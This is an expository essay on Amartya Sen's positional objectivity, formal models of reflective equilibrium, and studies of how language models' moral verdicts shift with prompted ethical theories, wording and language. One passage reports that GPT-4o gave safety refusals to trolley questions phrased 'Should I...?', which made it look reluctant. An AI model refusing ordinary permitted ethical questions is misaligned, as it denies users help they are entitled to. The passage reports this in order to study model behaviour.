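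Sen answers by keeping the description general. In the 1993 paper, a condition counts as part of a position if it may influence observation and can apply to different people. His examples include being short-sighted, knowing a particular language and being able to count. In *The Idea of Justice* he added that the conditions should be "particularly non-mental", which seems to exclude the frightened man's terror. The distinction is unclear, since knowing a language is presumably a mental condition too. Gilardone and Baujard (2013) warn in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* that the definition risks being trivial or circular. If a position is whatever influences a judgment, judgments depend on positions by definition.

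Sen gives no rule for how much detail the description of a position should include, but the skilled-work example suggests first describing the position without the belief or the attitudes behind it, then looking for people who fit the description and disagree. If such people are common, the position does not compel the belief. A fuller description may still explain why a particular man believes that women cannot do the work, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree with him.

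### Reported illness in Kerala, Bihar and the United States

In his lecture, Sen applied the idea to health surveys. Life expectancy in the Indian state of Kerala was then more than 70 years, compared with an average of 57 for India, yet its people reported by far the most illness of any state. In Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, death rates were extremely high, but people reported very little illness. Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen had extended the comparison to the United States, where people reported the same illnesses at higher rates than in Kerala. If these reports were taken at face value, Americans would be the least healthy of these populations and people in Bihar among the healthiest.

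Sen attributes this to Kerala's much higher literacy and better public health services. Regular visits to a doctor reduce illness, but they also make people more aware of the illness they still have. A woman in Bihar who has coughed for years and never seen a doctor may think of coughing as an ordinary part of life, as her neighbours do. Sen found a similar pattern between the sexes. Indian women died at higher rates than men up to the age of 35 or 40, but typically reported no more illness, and sometimes much less. In a study of Bengal in 1944, after the famine, many widowers complained of "indifferent health", but hardly any widows did.

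Later research supports parts of this explanation. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports of disease with diagnostic tests on the same people. The reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease, so people can be ill without knowing it.

Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, found that Kerala had reported the most illness for decades. In a 2014 survey covering 333,104 people, the odds of a recent ailment being reported were about a third as high in Bihar as in Kerala, after adjustment for age, education, household spending and other factors. But the odds were about 41% lower for people with post-secondary education than for people with no schooling, which is the opposite of what Sen's explanation might suggest.

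This counts against a simple version of Sen's explanation, in which each person's schooling makes that person notice more illness. It counts less against a version in which clinics and common habits across the state affect everyone. People without schooling may also be so much sicker that they report more illness even though they overlook much of it. Kerala may actually have more illness to report, because people who would have died young elsewhere live long enough to develop chronic diseases. Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for age in only three broad bands, which would not fully remove that effect.

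Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate perception in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* They asked 2,311 Indian adults to value the same imaginary conditions, such as one with severe pain. The interviewer shortened a life in perfect health until the person considered it as good as ten years in the condition. Someone who settled on seven healthy years gave the condition a value of 0.7. The values did not differ significantly by wealth or education, and Jyani and colleagues concluded that positional objectivity plays no role in how people value health or report illness.

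That conclusion goes too far, because the interviewers told people what was wrong with them, whereas Sen's claim is about people who haven't noticed that anything is wrong. The values also varied with age, current illness and home state, all of which are part of a person's position. The average was 0.27 in Haryana and 0.06 in Tamil Nadu. Neither Kerala nor Bihar was in the sample. The study is good evidence that rich and poor Indians dislike a described illness about equally, but it doesn't show whether they are equally likely to recognise an illness of their own.

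### Combining what people see

Someone who wants to know how healthy people in Bihar are has to combine the survey answers with death rates and medical examinations. Sen calls this kind of trans-positional assessment "discriminating aggregation". He compares it to social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual rankings into a collective one. In his comparison, each position is treated like an individual. The aggregation is discriminating because the views from different positions need not count equally.

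Suppose one person tosses a fair coin, looks at it and covers it. A second person who has to bet should treat heads and tails as equally likely, and so should anyone else who can't see the coin. That estimate is positionally objective. But an account that combines both positions gives priority to the person who looked.

With health, whose view gets priority depends on the question. A doctor can hardly diagnose a headache in someone who feels no pain, so the patient's report comes first. People often cannot feel high blood pressure, so there the measurement comes first. Sen also mentions coherence as a criterion, by which a view may deserve priority if it ties the other observations together. His explanation of the Indian surveys does this fairly well, since it accounts for both the answers and the death rates, while taking everyone at their word leaves the death rates unexplained.

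Sen warns that an appropriate trans-positional view may not exist, and may be ambiguous if it does. Social choice theory gives some reason for this caution, because its best-known results show that no method of combining rankings can meet several reasonable conditions at once. Adding more positions therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer.

Feminists have argued both that women's particular perspectives matter and that some moral claims about women's treatment are objectively true. These views can seem to conflict. In *Sen, Ethics, and Democracy* (2003), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that Sen's concept helps to resolve the conflict, because people can learn something important from a value judgment made from one social position, and that judgment may come to be widely shared. She describes democracy as a set of institutions for using such positional information intelligently,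 for shared ends. For example, if a village is deciding where to dig a well, the women who carry the water know things that the council needs to know.

Dumitru (2018), in *Feminism, Agency and Objectivity*, objects that Anderson arbitrarily confines the inquiry to a single state, even though people elsewhere may have relevant knowledge and claims of justice. Dumitru also thinks comparing positions would help mainstream feminism answer critics such as bell hooks, who argued that the movement treated the experience of well-off white women as that of women in general. The same criticism applies to attempts to include outsiders, because members of an excluded group do not all occupy the same position.

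Baujard and Gilardone (2020), in *"Positional Views" as the Cornerstone of Sen's Idea of Justice*, put positional views at the centre of Sen's work on justice, which most readers associate with capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. They contrast positional views with the individual preferences that economists usually take as given. If a woman in rural India says that her household is fair, then under a preference-based theory she counts as satisfied. On their reading, one should also ask what information and sentiments her position gives her. She may change her mind when she learns more, and the new view will still be her own.

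This is a reconstruction, since Sen never presents his theory that way, but it fits his examples well. Baujard and Gilardone expect collective deliberation to make such views more impartial, but Sen's account of family life suggests that the deliberation may never start, because people regard it as aberrant to dwell on conflicts of interest within a family. Interviewers who asked rural women about inequality between the sexes typically found little sense of unfairness, even though women fared worse in mortality, literacy and nutrition. Sen thinks this perception of harmony helps to sustain the inequality.

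### From observation to ethics

Sen had used the idea of position in ethics before he applied it to science and health surveys. He was responding to critics of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Bernard Williams and others argued that committing a murder is worse than failing to prevent someone else from committing one, even though both cases end with one victim and one murderer. Sen replied that the murderer has no reason to evaluate the outcome as a bystander would. Othello cannot regard Desdemona's death as other people can, because he strangled her. Anyone in Othello's position would have the same reason for horror, so that reason is not a personal quirk.

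Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, asks whether two people could face the same situation, agree about the values in it, and still reach different conclusions about what they ought to do. Thomas first answers that they could not, because people's reasons for acting depend on the values they see in a situation. Sen can reply that the agent's own role is part of what the agent has to evaluate, which seems a good but limited answer.

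But it does not extend to disagreements between cultures. Sen's murderer and bystander share ethical values and differ only in what they have done, whereas Maria and her critic have the same role, since neither has a stake in the friend's decision, but differ in their values. Both of their judgments could be called positionally objective if we included their values in the description of their positions, but that brings back the problem of the complete description, under which any moral belief would count as positionally objective.

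Othello's case also differs from the skilled-work case in a way that can be easy to miss in Sen's vocabulary. Othello's position gives him a special responsibility, and he is not making a mistake that someone in another country could correct. Maria's friend may likewise be right to feel more bound to her father than a stranger would. The man who thinks women incapable of skilled work, by contrast, has a false belief, and his position helps keep him from seeing that. Wider consultation should correct him, but it need not persuade the friend to feel about her father as a stranger does.

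The comparison with the moon has another limit. Optics explains why the moon looks small from the earth, and astronomers can measure its actual diameter. Nobody has a comparable theory that explains why a duty to parents seems large in one society and small in another, and also gives its true size. In the case of the rural women, Sen can use mortality figures as a check, along with the premise that dying young is bad, which the women would presumably accept. But no such figure would settle whether a daughter's career matters more than her father's wish to have her nearby.

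The argument still works for moral judgments that rest on factual beliefs, such as the Athenian belief that a city needed infanticide, or Maria's belief that old people generally do well in paid care. Both beliefs could be objective illusions in Sen's sense. For values that don't rest on factual beliefs, Sen relies on public discussion to make judgments better informed and less parochial. Discussion provides weaker support than measurement, since everyone involved may agree on something false.

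### The position of a language model

A language model has no physical standpoint on moral questions, but we can describe its position by its training text, the people who rated its answers, and the aims its developer trained it to meet. For many current models, these include a large share of English-language web text, raters following a company's instructions, and the aim of being helpful without causing harm or offence.

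As with people, the description of a model's position has to remain general, because if it listed every number inside the model, every answer would be positionally objective. The test is whether another model that fits the general description would reach a different verdict. Researchers studying people have to hope that suitable dissenters exist, but a developer can create them by training two models on the same corpus with different raters, or with the same raters given different instructions. An easier test is to compare a model before and after the rating stage. If a verdict appears only afterwards, the corpus alone did not produce it. This comparison needs care, because models at the earlier stage tend to continue a text instead of answering a question.

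Several confident judgments are worth testing this way. A model might tell Maria's friend that her first duty is to her own life. Russo and colleagues found a heavy reliance on autonomy, so this advice may reflect the corpus or the raters more than her circumstances. A model might also treat a question about grief as purely psychological, which could reflect what raters thought appropriate for a general audience. And it might assert that most people now accept that adult children may live where they like. If that factual claim merely reflects who writes most of the text on the web, it is an objective illusion that a good international survey could expose.

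Agreement between models is weak evidence that a moral judgment doesn't depend on their position. Models with overlapping training text and similar aims may agree for the same reason that ten people in one field agree that the moon looks small. The judgment that cruelty for amusement is wrong is probably less dependent on the models' position, because moral traditions with little common history also condemn such cruelty. But the evidence that they do has to come from the traditions themselves, since a model's summary of them is made from the same position as its moral judgment.

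Some of a model's judgments should depend on its position. A pharmacist who has seen a patient's prescription can properly discuss a dose with them, but a model should be more careful about the same dose because it cannot check who is asking and may be answering the same question for thousands of other people. If a developer trained the model to always answer as the pharmacist would, the model would lose this caution along with any bias.

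## How could an added perspective change where reflection ends?

Maria could listen carefully to someone raised to put parents first and still give her friend the same advice. Whether a distant perspective changes her conclusion depends on what she does with it. An import is anything she takes from such a perspective. In reflective equilibrium, a reasoner adjusts her judgments and principles until they fit together. An import can add a judgment to account for, offer a rival principle, or give her a reason to withdraw a judgment she already holds.

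Suppose a man from a village where old people live with their children tells Maria that a son who pays for a carer but never visits has failed his father. If she comes to share that judgment, she has to account for it along with her others. She can either explain it by her principle that people owe close relatives any help they can give without much sacrifice, or treat it as an exception.

The man might instead propose the principle that being someone's child creates duties of care, whether or not the child agreed to them. Maria can find this useful without accepting any new judgment, because she was already sure that leaving the father with nothing would be wrong. The man's principle explains this directly, whereas she had to adjust her own to allow for it.

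Or he might tell her how the old people he knew fared after moving into paid care. If she approves of hiring a carer because she believes old people generally do well with one, and he has good evidence that they often don't, she has a reason to withdraw her approval.

The same sentence can enter reflection as a judgment or as a principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judgments express a person's actual moral outlook, while principles are candidate representations of that outlook. "Children owe their parents care" is a judgment if Maria believes it, and a principle if she is testing whether it accounts for her moral views. The distinction matters because summaries of a distant tradition tend to consist of its principles, and listeners can easily drop a principle that accounts for few of their own judgments.

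### A formal model of the process

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer program. A fixed pool of sentences represents the topic, and a fixed set of arguments determines which sentences imply which. The reasoner has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of sentences serving as principles. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory:

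Score = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights (αA, αS and αF) add up to 1, and each measure runs from 0 to 1.

- **Account** is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. The reasoner loses a full point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 of a point for each implication of the theory that she has not accepted.
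- **Systematicity** rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. A theory with a single principle always gets full marks.
- **Faithfulness** is how well the reasoner's initial commitments survive. She loses a point for each one she drops or reverses, and nothing for adding new ones.

To calculate account or faithfulness, the program divides the points lost by the number of sentences in the pool (a sentence and its negation count as one), squares the result and subtracts that from 1. Small departures therefore lower the score only slightly.

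The reasoner starts from her initial commitments and picks the theory with the highest score. She then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. She repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and the process always stops. They call the result a full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

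Beisbart and colleagues use an example with seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Sentences 1 and 2 are therefore rival principles. The model gives account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. They tried four sets of initial commitments to check that the model behaves sensibly, but these tests can also be read as small experiments in adding a perspective.

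A reasoner who starts with 3, 4 and 5 adopts sentence 1 as her principle. If she also starts with sentence 2, having taken the rival principle on trust, she drops it and ends in the same place, because it came with no judgments of its own to explain. Adopting sentence 1 and everything it implies gives her the maximum score for account and systematicity, and she gives up one initial commitment. Her faithfulness is 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980, and her total is 0.998. If she adopted sentence 2 instead, she would have to drop 3 and reverse 4, which would lower her total to 0.992.

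When a reasoner starts with sentences 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, each of the two principles implies three of her five commitments, so the program chooses between them at random. If she starts by rejecting 6 instead of accepting it, she adopts sentence 1 and gives up 7. Changing one judgment decides the outcome here only because the principles were tied.

The weights also affect how much an import can change, so whoever sets them has some control over the outcome. Critics such as Brandt have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. In *Virtuously Circular*, a doctoral thesis on the model, Freivogel (2023) shows that if account and faithfulness swap weights in the tied case, the reasoner can adopt sentence 1 while keeping all five of her initial commitments, including 6, which sentence 1 rules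 out. This result scores 0.992, the same as the consistent result under the original weights. If faithfulness to her initial commitments has enough weight, a reasoner can therefore adopt a new principle without changing any of her judgments.

Freivogel found the same pattern when running the model on ten randomly generated sets of arguments. Among the end points with the best possible score, an average of 74% were full equilibria when account had more weight than faithfulness, compared with 13% otherwise.

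The model idealizes its reasoner in two ways that matter for imports: she already knows every sentence in the pool, and at each step she compares every consistent theory, of which there are 1,163 in the seven-sentence example. She therefore never needs an import to supply a principle she had not thought of, though real people often do.

The model also treats all initial commitments as equally credible. If the reasoner learns that one rests on a mistake, dropping it still counts against her faithfulness. To represent a reason to withdraw a judgment, one has to delete that judgment from the starting set and run the program again.

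### Do reasoners with different starting points converge?

A skewed starting point does harm, and added perspectives are needed, only if careful reasoners who start in different places can reach different conclusions. Freivogel tested whether they do by generating 13,000 random sets of arguments, each over seven sentences, and giving two reasoners different random commitments on each set. In 2,444 of these pairs, each reasoner had exactly one full equilibrium to reach. The two reasoners reached the same equilibrium in 648 of those 2,444 pairs, or about 27%.

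Reflection did bring the reasoners closer in a weaker sense, because their commitments were more often compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets without contradiction. Among pairs in which both reasoners reached a full equilibrium, 7% had compatible commitments at the start and 31% did at the end. Reflection also reduced the variety of views. In a further 30 sets of arguments, Freivogel tried every possible starting point. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but only 22 of these equilibria were different. Still, in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another.

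Freivogel thinks the demand for systematicity explains most of the added agreement, because it excludes unsystematic theories wherever the reasoner begins. This may lead people who value systematic theories to agree more, but such theories can still be parochial. The percentages come from random sentences with no moral content, so they can't be used to predict how often real people would agree. But they show that the starting point can make a large difference even when everyone follows the method perfectly.

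The reasoners in these simulations had all the sentences from the start. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which cases arrive one at a time, which is closer to how people meet unfamiliar perspectives. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. When a reasoner's intuition about a new case conflicts with her rule, she can change the central case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case.

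To put one of their abstract examples in terms of care, suppose a reasoner has a rule about when a child should take in a parent. In the rule's central case, the parent is frail and the only child lives nearby but has no spare room. The rule also covers cases that differ from this one in a single feature. The reasoner then hears of a healthy parent whose only child lives nearby and has a spare room, and she feels that this child should take the parent in too. Her rule excludes this case because it differs from the central one in two features. She can include it by changing the central case to have either a healthy parent or a child with a spare room, but the two resulting rules will give different answers in some later cases.

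Ten reasoners who began with different rules ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. Even when they all began with the same rule, they diverged more as they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict gave them another choice about how to resolve it. An added judgment can therefore change where a reasoner ends up without bringing her closer to the person who supplied it.

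Baumgaertner and Lassiter also assume that reasoners never reopen a case they have already decided. They chose this assumption to make equilibrium easier to reach, not because they found that people reason this way. But for anyone who does, a perspective added late can change the rule less than one added early.

### An invented example: ten judgments about aged parents

The numbers in this invented example only illustrate the mechanism. Maria has ten judgments about caring for elderly parents and is considering two principles. P1 is that a child owes a parent only the care the child has freely chosen to give. P2 is that the relationship itself creates duties of care, chosen or not.

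Six of her judgments fit only P1 (for example, that a son may take a job abroad while his mother is frail). Two fit only P2 (for example, that leaving a father without any help would be wrong). Two fit both (for example, that a daughter who has promised to take her father in should do so). In total, eight judgments fit P1 and four fit P2.

Suppose Maria chooses whichever principle fits more of her initial judgments. This rule is simpler than the formal model but related to it. In the model, a reasoner who adopts a single principle and adjusts all her commitments to match it gets the maximum score for account and systematicity. Rival principles are then ranked by how many initial judgments each makes her give up. The count leaves out compromises, such as P1 with an exception.

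If we add k judgments that fit only P2, and Maria gives each one w times the weight of a judgment of her own, P2's total becomes 4 + w × k while P1's stays at 8. P2 therefore wins only when w × k is greater than 4.

| What Maria hears | P1 | P2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8 | 4 | P1 wins |
| Two added judgments, weight 1 | 8 | 6 | P1 wins |
| Four added judgments, weight 1 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
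| Five added judgments, weight 1 | 8 | 9 | P2 wins |
| Two added judgments, weight 1, and reasons to withdraw three of P1's | 5 | 6 | P2 wins |

In the last row, three of the judgments that fit only P1 depend on the belief that old people do as well in paid care as with their families. The three judgments are that a son may take a job abroad, a daughter may hire a carer instead of moving home, and a family may choose a care home over the father's objections. Suppose the two imports come with good evidence that this belief is false, and that people where Maria lives hold it because they rarely see the inside of a care home. The belief is then a local illusion, and Maria withdraws all three judgments.

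If r is the number of judgments withdrawn from P1 alone, P2 wins when w × k + r is greater than 4. Far fewer imports are needed when they work as scrutiny, because each can remove every judgment that depends on the belief it discredits, while an import that works as a vote adds only its own weight. The difference grows with the number of judgments. If Maria had a thousand judgments in the same proportions, 800 would fit P1 and 400 would fit P2, and she would need 401 added judgments at weight 1 to change her mind. If two imports exposed a false belief behind 400 of the judgments that fit only P1, they would be enough for P2 to win by 402 to 400.

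A language model is more like the larger case, since it has learned from an enormous number of human judgments. A few paragraphs from another tradition could override those judgments only if the model gave the paragraphs far more weight than its training. The model would then be deferring to whoever wrote the prompt, and a bad perspective would change its conclusions just as easily as a good one.

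The result of a vote also depends on how Maria divides up her judgments. She could count "a son may take a job abroad" and "a daughter may take a job abroad" as one judgment or two, and by splitting enough judgments this way she could make P1 unbeatable. Scrutiny is less vulnerable to this because both versions depend on the same belief, so they both lose their support if that belief is discredited.

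But scrutiny helps P2 only if it removes judgments that fit P1 alone, because withdrawing a judgment that fits both principles leaves the gap unchanged. Maria should also examine the imports. If one of them depends on the false belief that all care homes neglect their residents, she should withdraw it too, which leaves the principles tied at five each.

### Does the reasoner filter out what would correct her?

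Maria has to judge each import by standards she already has. The imports that would correct her most may be the ones that seem most wrong to her, so she may reject those and keep the ones that agree with her. In the example, this filtering amounts to giving the added judgments a low weight. If each has a weight of 0.2, she needs 21 of them to change her mind instead of five, and if they have no weight, she won't change her mind however many are added.

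Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes a similar worry in the work of Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji, that someone with a systematically worked-out position is normally hard to dislodge using considerations they would accept as legitimate. Adding more perspectives may not help. Freivogel cites an argument by Strong that deep bias can persist even when a person considers many viewpoints, and that it can affect their background theories as well as their moral judgments.

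The invented example suggests a partial answer. Even if Maria gives the added judgments no weight, P2 wins 4 to 3 once she withdraws five of the judgments that fit only P1. She can think the visitor's morality absurd and still accept his evidence about care homes. She already had her standards for evidence too, but she uses them for medicine, money and much else, and they do not depend on her views about parents.

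Freivogel discusses an example from Stich and Nisbett in which a gambler bets on 23 because it has not come up for a long time. He believes that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to occur. His bets fit this principle, so he is in a narrow equilibrium. If he adds probability theory to his background beliefs, it conflicts with his principle. He could remove the conflict by rejecting probability theory, but that theory succeeds in so many other areas that he would lose far more by giving it up than by giving up his principle.

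The gambler has reasons to trust probability theory that do not depend on his views about roulette. People who hear about a distant moral tradition often have no such independent reasons to trust it, so they can dismiss its principles more easily. They may have independent reasons to trust factual evidence from the same source, which is another reason to expect scrutiny to pass the filter more often than votes do.

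Filtering also makes it harder to stay consistent. *Understanding* (2026) summarises the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that a wrong account is difficult to keep coherent, because the person defending it has to ignore many things they would normally consider. If Maria dismisses the visitor's judgment because he was simply raised to hold it, she has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to hers. If she trusts reports from nurses at home but not from nurses abroad, she needs a reason for that too. But people do live with such inconsistencies, especially when nobody asks them to explain.

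The objection is strongest for judgments that do not rest on factual beliefs. If Maria's six judgments expressed only the conviction that a person's life is her own to direct, an imported perspective could only add a vote, which she would weight as she chose, or offer a principle that she might come to find more convincing. Either way, her existing outlook would largely determine the result.

Maria may also filter the evidence by demanding more proof of unwelcome facts than of welcome ones. She can guard against this by deciding, before she hears from anyone, what would make her withdraw a judgment. For instance, she could commit to reconsidering the three judgments about paid care if people in care homes turned out to be lonelier than equally frail people living with their families. Before showing a model the distant perspective, a developer could likewise ask it what evidence would undermine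 its verdict, then check whether it applies that standard.

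## Do models reach different verdicts when given other ethical theories or another language?

A developer can add a perspective to a language model by putting an ethical theory in its instructions or by asking the question in another language. Suppose Maria's friend asks a model whether she has to move back to care for her father, and the answer is to keep her job and hire a carer. The developer then adds a Confucian account of what children owe their parents. This might change only the vocabulary, so that the answer mentions filial duty but is otherwise the same. It might change the reasons, so that the answer is still to keep the job, but now because her salary lets her support her father properly. Or it might change the verdict, so that the answer is to move home.

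Any of these can change without the others. A model that misreads a question can reach a new verdict without a new moral reason. A new reason can also matter when the verdict stays the same. If the friend keeps her job to support her father, she has to reconsider when the carer turns out to be unkind, but she may not have to if she keeps it because her life is her own.

### How often do verdicts change anyway?

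A researcher needs to know how often verdicts change without an added theory before crediting a new verdict to one. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five leading families judged 100 scenarios three times each, with extended reasoning on and off. In each of the ten set-ups, the yes-or-no verdict varied between repeats on at most 7 scenarios, while the theory the model gave as its basis varied on 4 to 22. The models' stated theories were therefore less stable than their verdicts.

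Changes in wording can have a larger effect. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on several forms of the trolley problem. The wording "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals in GPT-4o, which had made it seem reluctant to give the utilitarian answer. When asked whether the act is morally permissible, all four models leaned utilitarian. Someone who added a utilitarian text and reworded the question at the same time could easily credit the text for a change caused by the wording.

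Irrelevant material can also change a verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) examined the effect of morally irrelevant context. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), irrelevant emotional context can shift models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. To test whether an added theory itself changes a verdict, researchers therefore need to compare its effect with that of an irrelevant text of similar length and tone.

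### Telling a model which theory to use

Models change their verdicts when told which ethical standard to apply. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave models ten ethical prompts for trolley-type cases and recorded how often they chose to intervene. They intervened 82% of the time with a one-sentence utilitarian slogan and 63% of the time with a list of deontological rules, which judge acts by duties rather than results. With prompts about family or the law, they intervened less than 45% of the time.

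The reasons did not always change with the verdicts. Under the deontological prompt, the answer conflicted with the explanation in 14% of cases, compared with less than 6% under the utilitarian and virtue prompts. The deontological rules often included never harming innocents, but the models decided by consequences when the stakes were high.

The experiment shows that models can apply a moral theory on request. But open impartiality requires a reasoner to weigh a distant view against the judgments it already has, and a model can follow an instruction to be utilitarian without doing so.

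### Letting the model choose from 37 grounds

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, left the choice of theory to the model. Their team, which included the moral philosopher Peter Railton, wrote a menu of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning in six dimensions:

- **Normative authority** (7 grounds) concerns what makes a moral conclusion binding, such as reason, agreement or legitimate institutions.
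- **Value systems** (4) are psychologists' and social scientists' lists of basic values.
- **Ethical theories** (8) include utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics, which starts from relationships and dependence.
- **Cognitive reasoning strategies** (6) include working step by step and listing everyone affected.
- **Conflict handling strategies** (7) are ways to settle clashes between principles. They include versions of reflective equilibrium and of Smith's impartial spectator.
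- **Moral uncertainty** (5) covers what to do when unsure which theory is right.

In the method's first step, the model reads the situation and the menu and lists the grounds it considers relevant. In the second, it is told to reason from those grounds, and it gives its reasoning and answer in the user's language.

Lee and colleagues built a test set called MCLASH, with 1,852 situations in Chinese, English, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A model adapted American dilemmas to each culture, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean company such as Naver, and native speakers corrected the results. Each situation comes with descriptions of characters and their values. The model being tested answers yes, no or ambiguous when asked whether a given character would find an action acceptable.

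The researchers also used two existing test sets and scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here. A model scores high if it gives each kind of answer when that answer is correct and only then. The table shows the averages over all three sets for three small models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family.

| Model | No grounds | Grounds in the prompt | Grounds and added training |
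|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.28 | 56.09 (+0.81) | 59.51 (+4.23) |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.22 | 54.76 (−0.46) | 58.24 (+3.02) |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.08 | 50.62 (−3.46) | 54.71 (+0.63) |

Prompting alone helped one model slightly and hurt the other two. For the added training, Lee and colleagues generated new dilemmas with characters whose stated priorities determine the right answer. They collected each model's reasoning, kept the examples that reached the right answer, and trained that model on them. All three models' average scores rose, although Gemma3-4B lost about 5 points on one of the three test sets.

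A model's score can barely change even when many of its verdicts do. When Gemma3-4B received the grounds in Malay, its MCLASH score rose by only 0.41 points, because its accuracy rose from 49% to 58% on clear-cut cases but fell from 66% to 42% on ambiguous ones.

Some of the benefit of training did not depend on having grounds in the prompt. On MCLASH, Qwen3-4B scored 58.81 before training, 61.37 after training with no grounds in the prompt, and 62.80 with them. The content of the grounds had a modest effect. In Korean, Hindi and Malay, the trained model averaged about 56.3 with no grounds, 55.9 with randomly chosen ones, and 57.9 with ones that the untrained model had selected as relevant.

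One published case shows how a model can name a theory without using it. Off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down 25 alder trees, and their chief thought they could keep the wood. The state ethics commission reprimanded him. The character in the test values ethical conduct in public service but also thinks honest mistakes deserve forgiveness, so the right answer to whether she would accept punishing him is "ambiguous". Qwen3-4B selected ten grounds but explicitly mentioned only two of them in its reasoning, institutions and responsibility. Both favoured punishment, and the model answered yes.

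Annotators checked 20 cases in each of three languages to see how common this was. Before training, the model used 52% of its selected grounds in English, 42% in Hindi and 32% in Chinese. Training raised these figures to 61%, 52% and 37%. Lee and colleagues caution that using a ground here means mentioning and applying it. In some cases the trained model mentioned more grounds but never weighed them against each other.

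The scoring limits what the experiment can show about a skewed starting point, because the model earns points for working out what a described character would think. A model could score perfectly and still give Maria's friend the same advice as before when she asks in her own name. Applying someone else's values is useful for open impartiality, but a high score doesn't show whether the model ever weighs those values against its own.

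The 37 grounds are also mostly Western, and none is named for Ubuntu, Confucian, Buddhist or Islamic ethics. Lee and colleagues found that contractarianism, which asks whether everyone affected could agree to an action under fair conditions, raised scores substantially in both Korean and Chinese. They connect this with a Confucian view of obligations as mutual. But a Confucian son's duty to care for his father does not depend on whether the two could have agreed to it under fair conditions, so this connection seems to restate one tradition in another's terms, the kind of translation that worried Mei. Their transfer experiment also gives little support to a cultural explanation. Korean and Hindi share a word order, and training in either improved scores in the other by 2.1 points. Training in Chinese improved Korean scores by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean slightly lowered Chinese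 scores.

### Asking in another language

Changing the language of a prompt might lead a model to draw on the moral views of that language's speakers, even though it adds no explicit theory. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 13 publicly downloadable models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two English test sets and one Chinese set into the other languages. A fourth set, UNIMORAL, has separate dilemmas and human judgments for each language.

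The models' verdicts changed fairly often between languages. On the test sets that came from English, their verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish on 18% of items, Russian on 20% and Chinese on 21%, and verdicts in the other languages differed more. Repeating the questions in one language would probably produce less variation, although the repeated trials described earlier used much stronger models.

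Results on UNIMORAL suggest that asking a model in a given language does not make it adopt the morality of that language's speakers. When asked in each group's own language, models matched the judgments of English speakers best, with an F1 score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. The dilemmas differ between languages, so some may be harder. But on the Chinese test set, which had the same items in every language, the models matched the Chinese judgments best when asked in Russian.

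The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model rate how much the explanations of the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism came first in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, with between 38% and 56% of the total weight. In Hindi, deontology came first with 38%. This loosely fits research that finds a greater emphasis on duty in South Asia, but Hindi was also the language in which the models' verdicts were furthest from those of its speakers.

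The study's prompts and its list of theories both weaken the finding that reasons converge across languages. Some of the prompts told the model which theory to apply, and one introduced it as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Since the instructions were similar in every language, they would have made the reasons similar too. The list of ten theories had no Confucian or Buddhist entry, so the rating model would have had to classify a Confucian argument as something like virtue or care ethics.

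Farid and colleagues also checked, without relying on these labels, whether the values that native speakers reported in a questionnaire predicted the models' choices on the same dilemmas. Concern for care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 194 dilemmas per language, the analysis could have missed a weak connection, but if the models had learned the speakers' values, the connection should have been strong.

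Verdicts may differ between languages partly because models understand some languages poorly. As the Qwen3.5 models increased in size from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), their scores rose most in Arabic and Hindi. We would expect this if many of the smaller models' unusual verdicts were mistakes.

In one example from the study, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model has to judge whether this explanation is reasonable. The English answer was yes, because her overwork is a fair and relevant factor. The Russian answer was also yes, but because such breaks may show that the trainer is inefficient. The Arabic answer was no, because she can no longer train people effectively and continuing with her would be pointless. That is a reason to stop, so it contradicts the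 Arabic verdict, which can be explained as an inconsistency without a theory of Arab ethics.

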